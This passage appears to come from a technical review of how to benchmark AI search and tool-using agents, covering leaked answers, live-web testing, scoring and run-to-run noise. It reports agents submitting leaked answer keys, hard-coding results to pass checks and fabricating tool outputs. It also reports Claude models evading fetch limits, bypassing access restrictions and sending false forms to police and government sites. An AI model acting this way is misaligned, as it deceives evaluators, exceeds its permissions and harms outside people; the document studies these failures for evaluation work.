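A full grid runs every model in every scaffold, so it can measure how models and scaffolds interact and show where rankings reverse. *Harness-Bench* (2026) does this with seven scaffolds and 300 tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a smaller comparison on scientific tasks, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither scaffold was consistently better.

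The main objection to a grid is that it takes many attempts, and the total grows with the number of models multiplied by the number of scaffolds. ShellBench needed 84,600 attempts. The averages also depend on which scaffolds the tester includes, and may describe a mix of scaffolds that nobody would use.

Zhang and colleagues accept either one fixed scaffold or a grid of models and scaffolds, as long as the tester discloses the scaffold. For a grid, they recommend reporting how much variance is due to models, to scaffolds and to their interaction, along with the number of pairs of models whose ranking reverses. Disclosure takes little effort and lets a reader see when two scores aren't comparable, but it doesn't make them comparable. A useful description includes the version of the model and scaffold, the host, the reasoning setting, the tools, the search engine, the limits and the number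 of attempts. It should also include how many runs failed for technical reasons and how the tester counted them, since the counting method alone doubled the reported gap for Opus on GAIA.

A builder choosing between two models for the small search agent can test both in the agent they will use, without running a large grid of models and scaffolds. Starace suggests adding at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a result is fragile. With 200 questions and three attempts at each, two models and two scaffolds require 2,400 runs. If the same model scores higher in both scaffolds, the builder can change the scaffold later with less risk of having chosen the wrong model. If the ranking reverses, the builder should choose the model and scaffold together and test them again after any major change to either.

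## Preventing leaked answers and other problems of testing on the live web

Researchers often publish their test questions and answers so that others can repeat the test. For a bare model, the main danger is that this material ends up in the training text. Using a test released after that text was collected avoids the problem. But a search agent can look up published answers during the test, however recent the test is, and copies of the answers tend to spread to more websites over time.

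Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that builds tests for language models, named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They found that Perplexity's search agents sometimes retrieved copies of the tests they were being given from Hugging Face, where people share datasets. In one run, an agent worked out its own answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge. It then found the official answer in a third party's copy of the test and submitted that instead.

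### Three levels of leakage

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides search-time contamination into three levels. The examples below use a question from an invented test, TownFacts: "Who became mayor of Calder Quay after Ines Falk resigned?"

| Level | What the agent retrieves | Example | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test metadata | a search result whose address suggests test material | a link to a TownFacts dataset | a program matches addresses against a list of patterns |
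| Question text | the question's wording or source passage, without the answer | a forum post that asks the question | a program divides the length of the longest matching string by the length of the question |
| Explicit answer | the question together with its official answer | an answer key that lists "Tomas Reid" | another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compares the page with the question and answer |

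The question is meant to make the agent find evidence such as a newspaper report of Reid's election, so such a report is not contamination. DeepSeek was instructed to count a page as a leak only if it contained long verbatim stretches of the question along with the right answer. A similar exam question about a patient of a different age did not count.

The metadata detector's patterns are too broad. They include all of GitHub and words such as "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about a blood test could match. The answer detector is more reliable. When people checked the 39 leaks it reported on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, its precision was 94.9%, so about 37 were real. On part of a second test, Medbullets, its precision was 100% and its recall (the share of real leaks that it found) was 83.3%. But the detector reported only ten leaks on all of Medbullets, so the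 recall figure is based on at most 12 real ones.

### How often answers leaked

Wang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's search agent, because its full trajectories are visible. They used six sets of medical and biological questions. The last column below is an upper limit that assumes the agent would have missed every leaked question without the leak.

| Test | Questions | With a leaked answer | Accuracy on those | Search off | Search on | Gain in points | Most that detected leaks could add |
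|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 97% | 89.00% | 91.28% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 42 | 98% | 91.96% | 94.86% | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 95% | 72.47% | 87.34% | 14.9 | 23.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 74% | 28.45% | 40.61% | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, subset | 149 | 3 | 100% | 15.44% | 24.83% | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 89% | 73.15% | 76.17% | 3.0 | 2.7 |

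Leakage was most common on MedMCQA, affecting 24% of its questions. The test draws on Indian medical entrance exams, which many exam-preparation sites reproduce. Across all six tests, the agent answered 94% of the leaked questions correctly. Wang and colleagues write that accuracy on leaked questions exceeded 95% regardless of difficulty, but their results for MedXpertQA and Medbullets are lower. Finding the answer key doesn't guarantee a correct answer, partly because some websites list the options in a different order.

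Leakage could explain anywhere from very little to all of the gain from search on the first three tests, since the agent would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. On MedXpertQA, leakage can explain almost none of the gain.

A high leakage rate can have little effect on a score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, but search raised its accuracy only from 97% to 99%. Step Deep Research opened such pages for nine questions, and Valyu, an agent that draws on curated sources such as the PubMed database of medical papers, opened none.

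Valyu's protection against leaked answers did not extend to PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. Wang and colleagues give Valyu's leakage rate on PubMedQA as 78% in one place and 65% in another. Some of this leakage may not be cheating, because a doctor with the same question would also look for the source paper.

### Dividing one search gain into steps

The subset of Humanity's Last Exam contains 149 biology and chemistry questions that reviewers had checked for errors. Three versions of the system separate the effect of training from the effect of search:

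| Version | Correct answers | Accuracy | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, the base model | 19 | 12.75% | – |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, search off | 23 | 15.44% | 2.7 points from agent training |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, search on | 37 | 24.83% | 9.4 points from search |

Training made a difference of four correct answers, which could easily be chance. Search added 14 correct answers. The agent found leaked answers to three questions and got all three right, so detected leaks explain at most three of the 14, or about a fifth of the gain. If the agent would have got all three wrong without the leaks, its accuracy with search would have been 22.8% and the gain from search 7.4 points.

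The detector found three leaks and, at a recall of 83%, may have missed about one more. Leaks could explain the whole gain only if the detector had missed 11 of 14, a recall of 21%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from legitimate search, although 149 questions are too few to measure that gain precisely.

### Are leaked questions equally hard?

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated performance by up to 4% on this subset. The figure matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.83%) and on the 77 questions with no suspicious address in the search results (20.78%). Attributing this gap to contamination assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard.

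The study's results can be used to test that assumption. For some questions, the agent saw a suspicious address but never retrieved the question text or the answer. If these questions were as hard as the clean ones and an address alone gave no help, accuracy should be the same on both.

| Test | No suspicious address | Suspicious address only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 92.78% | 88.03% | −4.8 |
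| MMLU, medical | 94.24% | 94.74% | +0.5 |
| MedMCQA | 90.24% | 84.37% | −5.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 37.64% | 44.28% | +6.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, subset | 20.78% | 27.27% | +6.5 |
| Medbullets | 74.38% | 80.25% | +5.9 |

The differences for MedMCQA and MedXpertQA are more than three standard errors from zero, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Missed leaks can't explain the MedXpertQA result either, because it amounts to more than 60 questions and, judging by the recall figure, about five leaks were missed. The groups probably differ in difficulty. Agents tend to search longer on hard questions and so have more chances to come across a suspicious address, which could explain the negative differences. The positive ones may come from well-documented topics, which are easier to research and more common on exam sites.

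The assumption also gives an absurd result on MedMCQA, the test with by far the most leaked answers. The subtraction that gives 4 points of inflation on Humanity's Last Exam gives −2.9 points on MedMCQA, which would mean that leaked answers lowered scores. The 4-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of inflation. The upper limit of 2 points is safer for the Humanity's Last Exam subset, though it doesn't account for any missed leaks.

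Wang and colleagues also examined when the agent reached a correct answer, using a Cox model, a method that medical researchers use to study survival times:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

Here h(t) is the rate at which the agent first reaches a correct answer at step t, and h₀(t) is that rate without leakage. Each x becomes 1 once the corresponding level of leakage has occurred, and exp(β) is the factor by which that level multiplies the rate. An explicit answer multiplied the rate by 2.2 to 8.9, depending on the test. Suspicious addresses alone lowered the rate on five of the six tests. The largest factor, 8.9, comes from only three questions on Humanity's Last Exam and has a 95% interval of 2.5 to 32.

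On MedQA, the accuracy of the agent's tentative answers rose even more sharply, from 7.7% before a leak to 89.7% one step later. But the researchers counted a step with no stated answer as wrong, and the same agent scored 89% on this test without searching, so most of the "wrong" answers before a leak were probably blanks.

Rerunning the same questions without the leak avoids comparing questions of unequal difficulty. Han and colleagues did this by blocking Hugging Face on the questions where Perplexity's agents had found a copy of the test. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. These questions made up about 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the effect on the whole score was half a point at most, which could still change the order of two closely matched agents.

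On GPQA, agents did no better on leaked questions than on clean ones, but Perplexity's Deep Research agent was less accurate on the leaked questions when rerun with Hugging Face blocked. Comparing leaked with clean questions had hidden this effect. A second run without the block would show how much of such a drop is due to chance.

### When the web changes between runs

Even with no leaked answers, two runs of the same test on the live web may not be comparable. Pages change, search engines reorder their results and websites go offline. If the Calder Quay council corrects its outdated page between two tests, the question becomes easier for the second agent. Once the town elects another mayor, the stored answer becomes wrong.

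Testers can also change the web. Han and colleagues asked for the removal or restriction of several copies of Humanity's Last Exam that they had found. This protects later tests, but anyone who repeats the experiment may find fewer leaks.

A tester who compares a new agent's score in December with an old agent's score in June can separate the two kinds of change by running the old agent again:

B₂ − A₁ = (B₂ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₁)

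A₁ and A₂ are the old agent's scores in June and December, and B₂ is the new agent's score in December. The first bracket compares the agents on nearly the same web. The second estimates the effect of changes in the web, but it also includes ordinary variation between runs. The method works only if the old agent's model and search service are still available in the same version. Alternating the two agents question by question keeps the time between their searches short.

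Saving every tool result lets a tester investigate a changed answer later, but it doesn't make the test fully repeatable. A new agent will write queries the old one never tried, and the saved file has no results for them.

### When test agents act on real websites

An agent with a browser can also act on the websites it visits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

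In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never forwarded to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The task made such an accident likely because it had a model act on real pages that nobody had checked first.

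Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that another test model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form. The department processed none of them. The White House then told all AI companies that they must report such incidents. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

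Tests of hacking ability carry greater risks. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while the model tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

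A model may have internet access even when its prompt says it doesn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. The model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A tester should therefore check from inside the test environment that outside connections fail.

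### What each remedy costs in realism

| Remedy | What can still go wrong | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | copies of the test on other sites, and redirects | low for a few dataset hosts, higher for large sites that also hold useful pages |
| Date limits | updated pages, wrong dates and biased rankings | the agent loses legitimate recent sources |
| Fixed document collection | leaked answers inside the collection | the web's size, changes and faults mostly disappear |
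| Private or fresh questions | leaks after release, and real actions on websites | low, because the search itself stays live |
| Trajectory review | leaks that the reviewer misses | none, but it finds problems only after they occur |

Blocking websites takes little effort, but no blocklist is complete. Test designers often add canary strings, unusual codes that help developers keep test data out of training. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both include them, but Han and colleagues found that people who re-uploaded these tests had sometimes removed the codes, so a filter that looks for them will miss those copies.

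The right blocklist also depends on the search tool. In tests by Han and colleagues, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Wang and colleagues later found that Gemini had opened leaked answers on other sites. Since Claude has used link shorteners to get around limits on its fetching tool, the scaffold should check the final address after any redirect.

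Limiting a search by date does not reliably keep out leaked answers. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and searched only for pages dated before each question opened. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A model labelled which pages leaked the answer, and it agreed with human labels on 76% of a sample of pages.

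Some pages had changed since their publication date. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Other pages displayed the wrong date or were old articles with a box of links to current news. Search ranking can also leak information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pre-2022 pages, which ranked articles about conflict in the Middle East highly, although that date became associated with the Israel-Hamas war only in 2023.

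El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaked answers affect forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. On 93 questions with at least one page that gave away the answer, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with strongly leaking ones. Almost all of the apparent benefit of search on these questions came from leakage. The effect would be smaller on a full set of questions, because the researchers chose these 93 for their leaks.

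Using a fixed collection of documents solves more of these problems at once. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces live search with about 100,000 saved documents for questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires long searches for obscure facts. The collection has to contain all the evidence for each question and enough misleading documents to make the search difficult. Every agent searches the same material, and none can submit forms to real organisations such as the police. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes live search as more realistic but harder to control and reproduce.

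The main drawback is that the designers build the collection around the questions and include the answers, so an agent never has to recognise that the web has no answer. *CORE* also used a general web collection of 400 billion tokens that other researchers had assembled independently of the test, but only 57 questions were available for it, compared with 830 for *BrowseComp-Plus*. A collection can also leak answers if it includes copies of the test, so a tester should search it for the questions before using it.

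Newly written questions allow testing on the live web, because an answer key is unlikely to be online yet. LiveBrowseComp, described in The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, uses obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without search, so memory gives almost no help. Human testers took about as long as on the original BrowseComp and solved a similar share of the questions, which suggests that the new ones are not simply harder. However, someone has to keep writing and checking questions. Private questions stay usable longer, but a search agent may send their wording to an outside search engine, and publishing the agent's trajectories would expose them completely.

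Reviewing trajectories doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but how well it works depends on how much reviewers can see and how thoroughly they look. Wang and colleagues could see only the final output and the visited addresses for the commercial agents. Anthropic's first scan for the hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case. A wider scan of 481 million found no other cases as severe.

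A fixed collection of pages is best for comparing versions of the small search agent, because both versions search the same material. A smaller set of fresh questions on the live web can then show whether the better version handles outdated pages and failed downloads. The agent is unlikely to act on real sites, because it can't fill in forms and can open only pages that its searches return. If a live run finds a leaked answer, the tester can block the page containing it and rerun both versions on that question.

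## Scoring runs and reporting reliability

After the runs finish, the tester has to decide which ones succeeded. A program can compare the answer to the question about Calder Quay's mayor with a stored name. Booking an appointment or describing a forecast has no single correct wording, so the tester needs another method, and which one they choose can greatly change the result.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) scored the same runs in several ways. The agents worked with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Most tasks came with a reference text for comparison, but it only described or repeated the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and never contained the answer.

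### Three ways to score the same runs

The simplest method, text matching, accepts an answer that shares certain words with the reference. For example, an answer that mentions Mumbai passes even if it gives the wrong temperature. In the second method, three language models compare each answer with the reference and vote on whether to accept it.

Gurram's own method is a *structured validator*, a program that uses no language model. Apart from the calendar, the simulated tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so the program can work out what a correct run would have retrieved. It makes four checks, illustrated here with the request "Book a team meeting for 12 May at 10:00 if I'm free".

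| Check | What the program verifies | A run that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | the agent executed every required call, in a valid order | books the meeting without looking at the calendar |
| Arguments | the executed calls used the right values | looks up 12 June |
| Resulting state | the run made the right changes and no others | books the meeting twice |
| Answer | the answer gives every required value, and the correct tool results support each one | gives the time as 11:00 |

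A run must pass every check, but the third applies only to tasks that change something. The table gives the percentage of runs that each method marked correct.

| | Validator | Text matching | Three model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (35 runs) | 77.1 | 54.3 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.3 | 74.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.5 | 60.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.1 | 68.3 | 30.4 |
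| GPT-4o mini | 32.7 | 52.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.6 | 63.4 | 29.4 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with text matching and 5.6% with the validator on the same 306 runs. It executed no tools in 94% of the runs, but its answers named the city or event from the request, which was enough to match the reference. The two methods also ranked the seven models in almost unrelated orders.

The validator could also be wrong, so three people labelled 100 runs. They agreed closely with one another but only moderately with the validator. They had worked from the same uninformative references. Gurram then compared the 18 disputed runs with the correct tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the people in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had executed no tool but described a plausible result. This is good evidence for the validator, although only one person settled the disputes,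 and Gurram developed the rules while inspecting parts of the same data.

The benchmark's answer key, which was meant to list the correct calls for each task, also needed checking. For 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator could check, the key contradicted the user's request. Gurram worked out the correct calls from the requests instead. Scoring against the original key would have lowered overall accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

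The judges never saw the correct answers, so these results don't show that model judges are generally bad. Their agreement with people also varied widely with the choice of judge and prompt. A judge that receives the tool results might do much better.

A scoring program can be just as misleading if it checks the wrong thing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines a data-collection test whose original scorer graded the form of a submission. That scorer gave a file of invented records 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct file, and an empty file 0.648. The researchers had predicted that steadily worsening faults would hurt agents more than constant ones. GPT-5's results confirmed the prediction under the original scorer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers compared the submitted records with the true ones.

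### The effect of one wrong argument

Gurram also measured how much damage a single bad tool call does. The scaffold intercepted the agent's first call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then received the result of the altered call and continued the task. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs from seven models.

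| Scoring method | Errors without the change | Errors with it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
| Three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |
| Text matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 |

The judges' verdicts show no clear effect, since the 95% interval for the estimate runs from −0.2 to 5.6, which includes zero. The judges marked most answers wrong in both conditions, so few verdicts changed. Scoring by text matching made the wrong argument seem to help.

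Under the validator, 286 pairs went from right to wrong and 47 went from wrong to right. Chance probably accounts for many of the 47, because two identical sets of runs by GPT-4o mini received different verdicts on about 15% of tasks. In 157 of the 286 new failures, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. The answer also failed the check in 135 of those, so few of the new errors are due to the rule about arguments alone. Another 39 ended in a refusal, which the validator counts as an error even though it wouldn't mislead the user.

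Errors rose more when the altered call ran without an error message, from 26.3% to 71.0% in those 376 pairs. Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the change, so the 44.7-point difference describes this group and is not a clean estimate of the change's effect.

Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no call to corrupt. Its rise of only 0.6 points is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A robustness test should report how often the agent used its tools, because an agent that ignores them will look robust.

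The scoring method also changed how well a safeguard appeared to work. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With text matching, the monitor cut GPT-4o mini's wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut them to 37.1%, so most of the gain came from answering less often. Under the validator, the monitor did worse than random withholding. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, of which the agent without the monitor had got 100 wrong, while the same number of tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers.

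### Answers about calls that never ran

Gemini's low score came partly from a rule in the scaffold. Each reply could contain an "Action:" line with a tool call or a "Final Answer:" line. If a reply contained both, the scaffold accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. Nothing forced the model to stop writing after the call, so it could make up the tool's result and base its answer on that.

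Among the altered runs by proprietary models, 469 contained no executed tool call, and in 462 of these the model had written the call and the answer together. This differs from fabrication after a failed call because no tool ran. The rate of such made-up results ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open model. These rates are probably too low, since Gurram's detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

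A model can behave very differently in another scaffold. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs here and in 93.5% with native function calling. Gurram's prompt also omitted the tools' parameter names, and adding them raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 28.2% to 54.5%. In the small search agent, the scaffold should run any tool call it finds in a reply and discard any answer in the same reply.

The models in this study are old, and current ones may make fewer of these mistakes. The study also used simulated tools. In a pilot with 320 pairs of runs, agents made up results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, so simulation probably didn't cause the made-up results. But the pilot used different tasks and only OpenAI models, and it didn't repeat the wrong-argument test.

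### What the logs reveal

A validator detects only what its rules cover. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for other problems by reading trajectories. They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They then used a language model to search the logs from four of the benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of what it flagged.

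Some agents passed tasks without solving them. In eight runs on AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agent found the official answers online. On two scientific programming tests, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the automatic checks. In the logs, failures that received the same score also differed greatly. One agent might decline to book a flight while another booked it with the wrong credit card, and both would score zero.

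Other failures came from the test. On three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. AssistantBench's instructions are to return nothing if the agent can't find the answer, but the scaffold's instructions were to return some text and mark the answer as missing. Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the scorer marked these explanations as wrong answers. In a customer-service test, a scaffold's worked examples included real test questions. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

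Correcting such mistakes can change a score greatly. The project's website, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, lists Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code at 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. After manual grading, the score is 95.5%.

The project also made 36 comparisons between a lower and a higher reasoning setting, and the higher one gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. If reasoning made no difference, accuracy would be equal or lower in about half the comparisons, or slightly more, by chance. The result is evidence that extra reasoning didn't reliably help these models, but only weak evidence that it reduced their accuracy. The "high" setting for the Claude models was also only 4,096 tokens. In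 ShellBench, a much newer test, GPT-6.2 Astra did far better at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest.

### Noise from the machine

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested how much an agent's score depends on the memory and processing power available to it. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings. The strictest shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the loosest had no limit.

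Removing the limit raised the success rate by 6 points and cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. Fewer errors explain only part of the gain. Tripling the limit cut errors to 2.1% but didn't clearly change the success rate, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Going from the tripled limit to no limit raised the success rate by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The evaluation had become easier because the extra memory let the agent install large software libraries or run demanding tests.

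On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, raising memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Memory should hardly matter for the small search agent, but the 15-second page timeout might, because more pages would fail to load on a slow connection.

### Noise from one run to the next

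An agent's benchmark score varies between runs even when the setup stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 task attempts in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

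Runs still varied at zero temperature because of tiny differences in how computers carry out the calculations. Two such runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and eventually failed, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The number of full runs each agent needs depends on σ, the standard deviation of its score between runs, and δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level:

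n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These runs show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not on other tasks of the same kind.

Answering that second question requires more tasks because, as in the comparison of scaffolds, extra runs of the same tasks reduce only part of the uncertainty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) reports a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which would make the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

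A small test on τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, shows how noise can obscure a comparison between scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports the share of 15 retail tasks that each of three models completed under the benchmark's four scaffolds, with one attempt per task in each scaffold.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
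| Tool calling | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tool calling with examples | 73.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Actions only | 66.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| ReAct | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's scores differ by 26.7 points, or four tasks. But when the researchers repeated Sonnet's tool-calling run with nothing changed, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks. Chance could therefore explain many of the gaps in the table. ReAct's last place for all three models is more suggestive, but even if the scaffolds were equally good, all three models would share the same worst one about once in 16 tests.

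### One try, any try or every try

Repeated runs can also show what kind of agent lies behind an average. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the usual measures are:

| Measure | Usual name | Formula | With p = 80% and k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one try | pass@1 | p | 80% |
| Success in at least one of k tries | pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 99.97% |
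| Success in all k tries | pass^k | pᵏ | 32.8% |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can thus appear nearly perfect or quite unreliable. The 99.97% figure matters when something, such as a program's test suite, can pick out the successful attempt. A person who asks the search agent about a mayor usually gets one answer and can't tell whether it is correct. The 32.8% figure matters more when an agent has to do the same job every day without supervision.

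The formulas fail for a whole benchmark, because some tasks are harder than others. Three agents that all average 80% can have very different results over five tries:

| Success rate in one try | At least one of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 99.5% | 53.9% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

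Real agents' results can differ greatly from those in the first row. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per try in one scaffold. With that average, the formulas give 87.9% of tasks solved in at least one of five tries and 0.5% solved in all five. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%.

A tester should therefore calculate the measures for each task and then average them. If a task has c successes in n runs, the estimates are:

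at least one of k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

As in the McNemar test, C(n, k) counts combinations, and it is zero when there are fewer than k runs to choose from. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, the estimates are 100% and 22.2%. Using 0.8⁵ for the second would give 32.8%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates the figure on average.

Attempts at the same task may not be independent either. Five runs may all hit the same outage or read the same outdated council page. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that under shared conditions like these, the chance of succeeding every time is at least pᵏ. An earlier attempt can also affect a later one, for example by booking the only free appointment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore applies the formulas only when attempts leave nothing behind that could affect later ones.

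These measures can also show what a change to the agent achieved. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. The share of tasks it completed in one try rose by 3.9 to 14.5 points across five types of business, but the share it completed at least once in 20 tries barely changed. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do, without enabling it to do many new ones.

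In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on all three attempts on 31.2% of one group of tasks. It succeeded at least once on 54.2% and failed every time on the other 45.8%. On another group, 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once. Agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is right, because an agent can repeat the same mistake. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical test, separates cases in which all the attempts agree on the right answer from those in which they agree on a wrong one.

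### Reliability beyond success rates

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They proposed twelve measures of reliability in four groups and tested 15 models on GAIA and τ-bench.

| Group | What the tester measures | How | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether runs agree in outcome, actions, order of actions and use of resources | five runs of each task | outcomes varied, and agents often chose similar actions in a different order |
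| Robustness | how much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | faults with 20% probability, renamed fields and five rewordings | most models coped with faults and formats, but many did worse after rewording |
| Predictability | whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy and separates right answers from wrong ones | the agent rates its confidence after each task | newer models were better calibrated, but no better at separating right from wrong on GAIA |
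| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is | a model reads the logs | newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. They tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with only one scaffold per benchmark, so later systems may do better.

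Consistency scores need careful interpretation. The score for outcomes is the average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. A task solved in four out of five runs scores 0.36, while a task that is never solved scores 1, the same as one that is always solved. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run averages 0.2 instead of 0.

Errors in the answer key can distort these measures too. An earlier audit found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. With all 50, the agents looked less well calibrated, because the benchmark marked some confident, correct answers as wrong.

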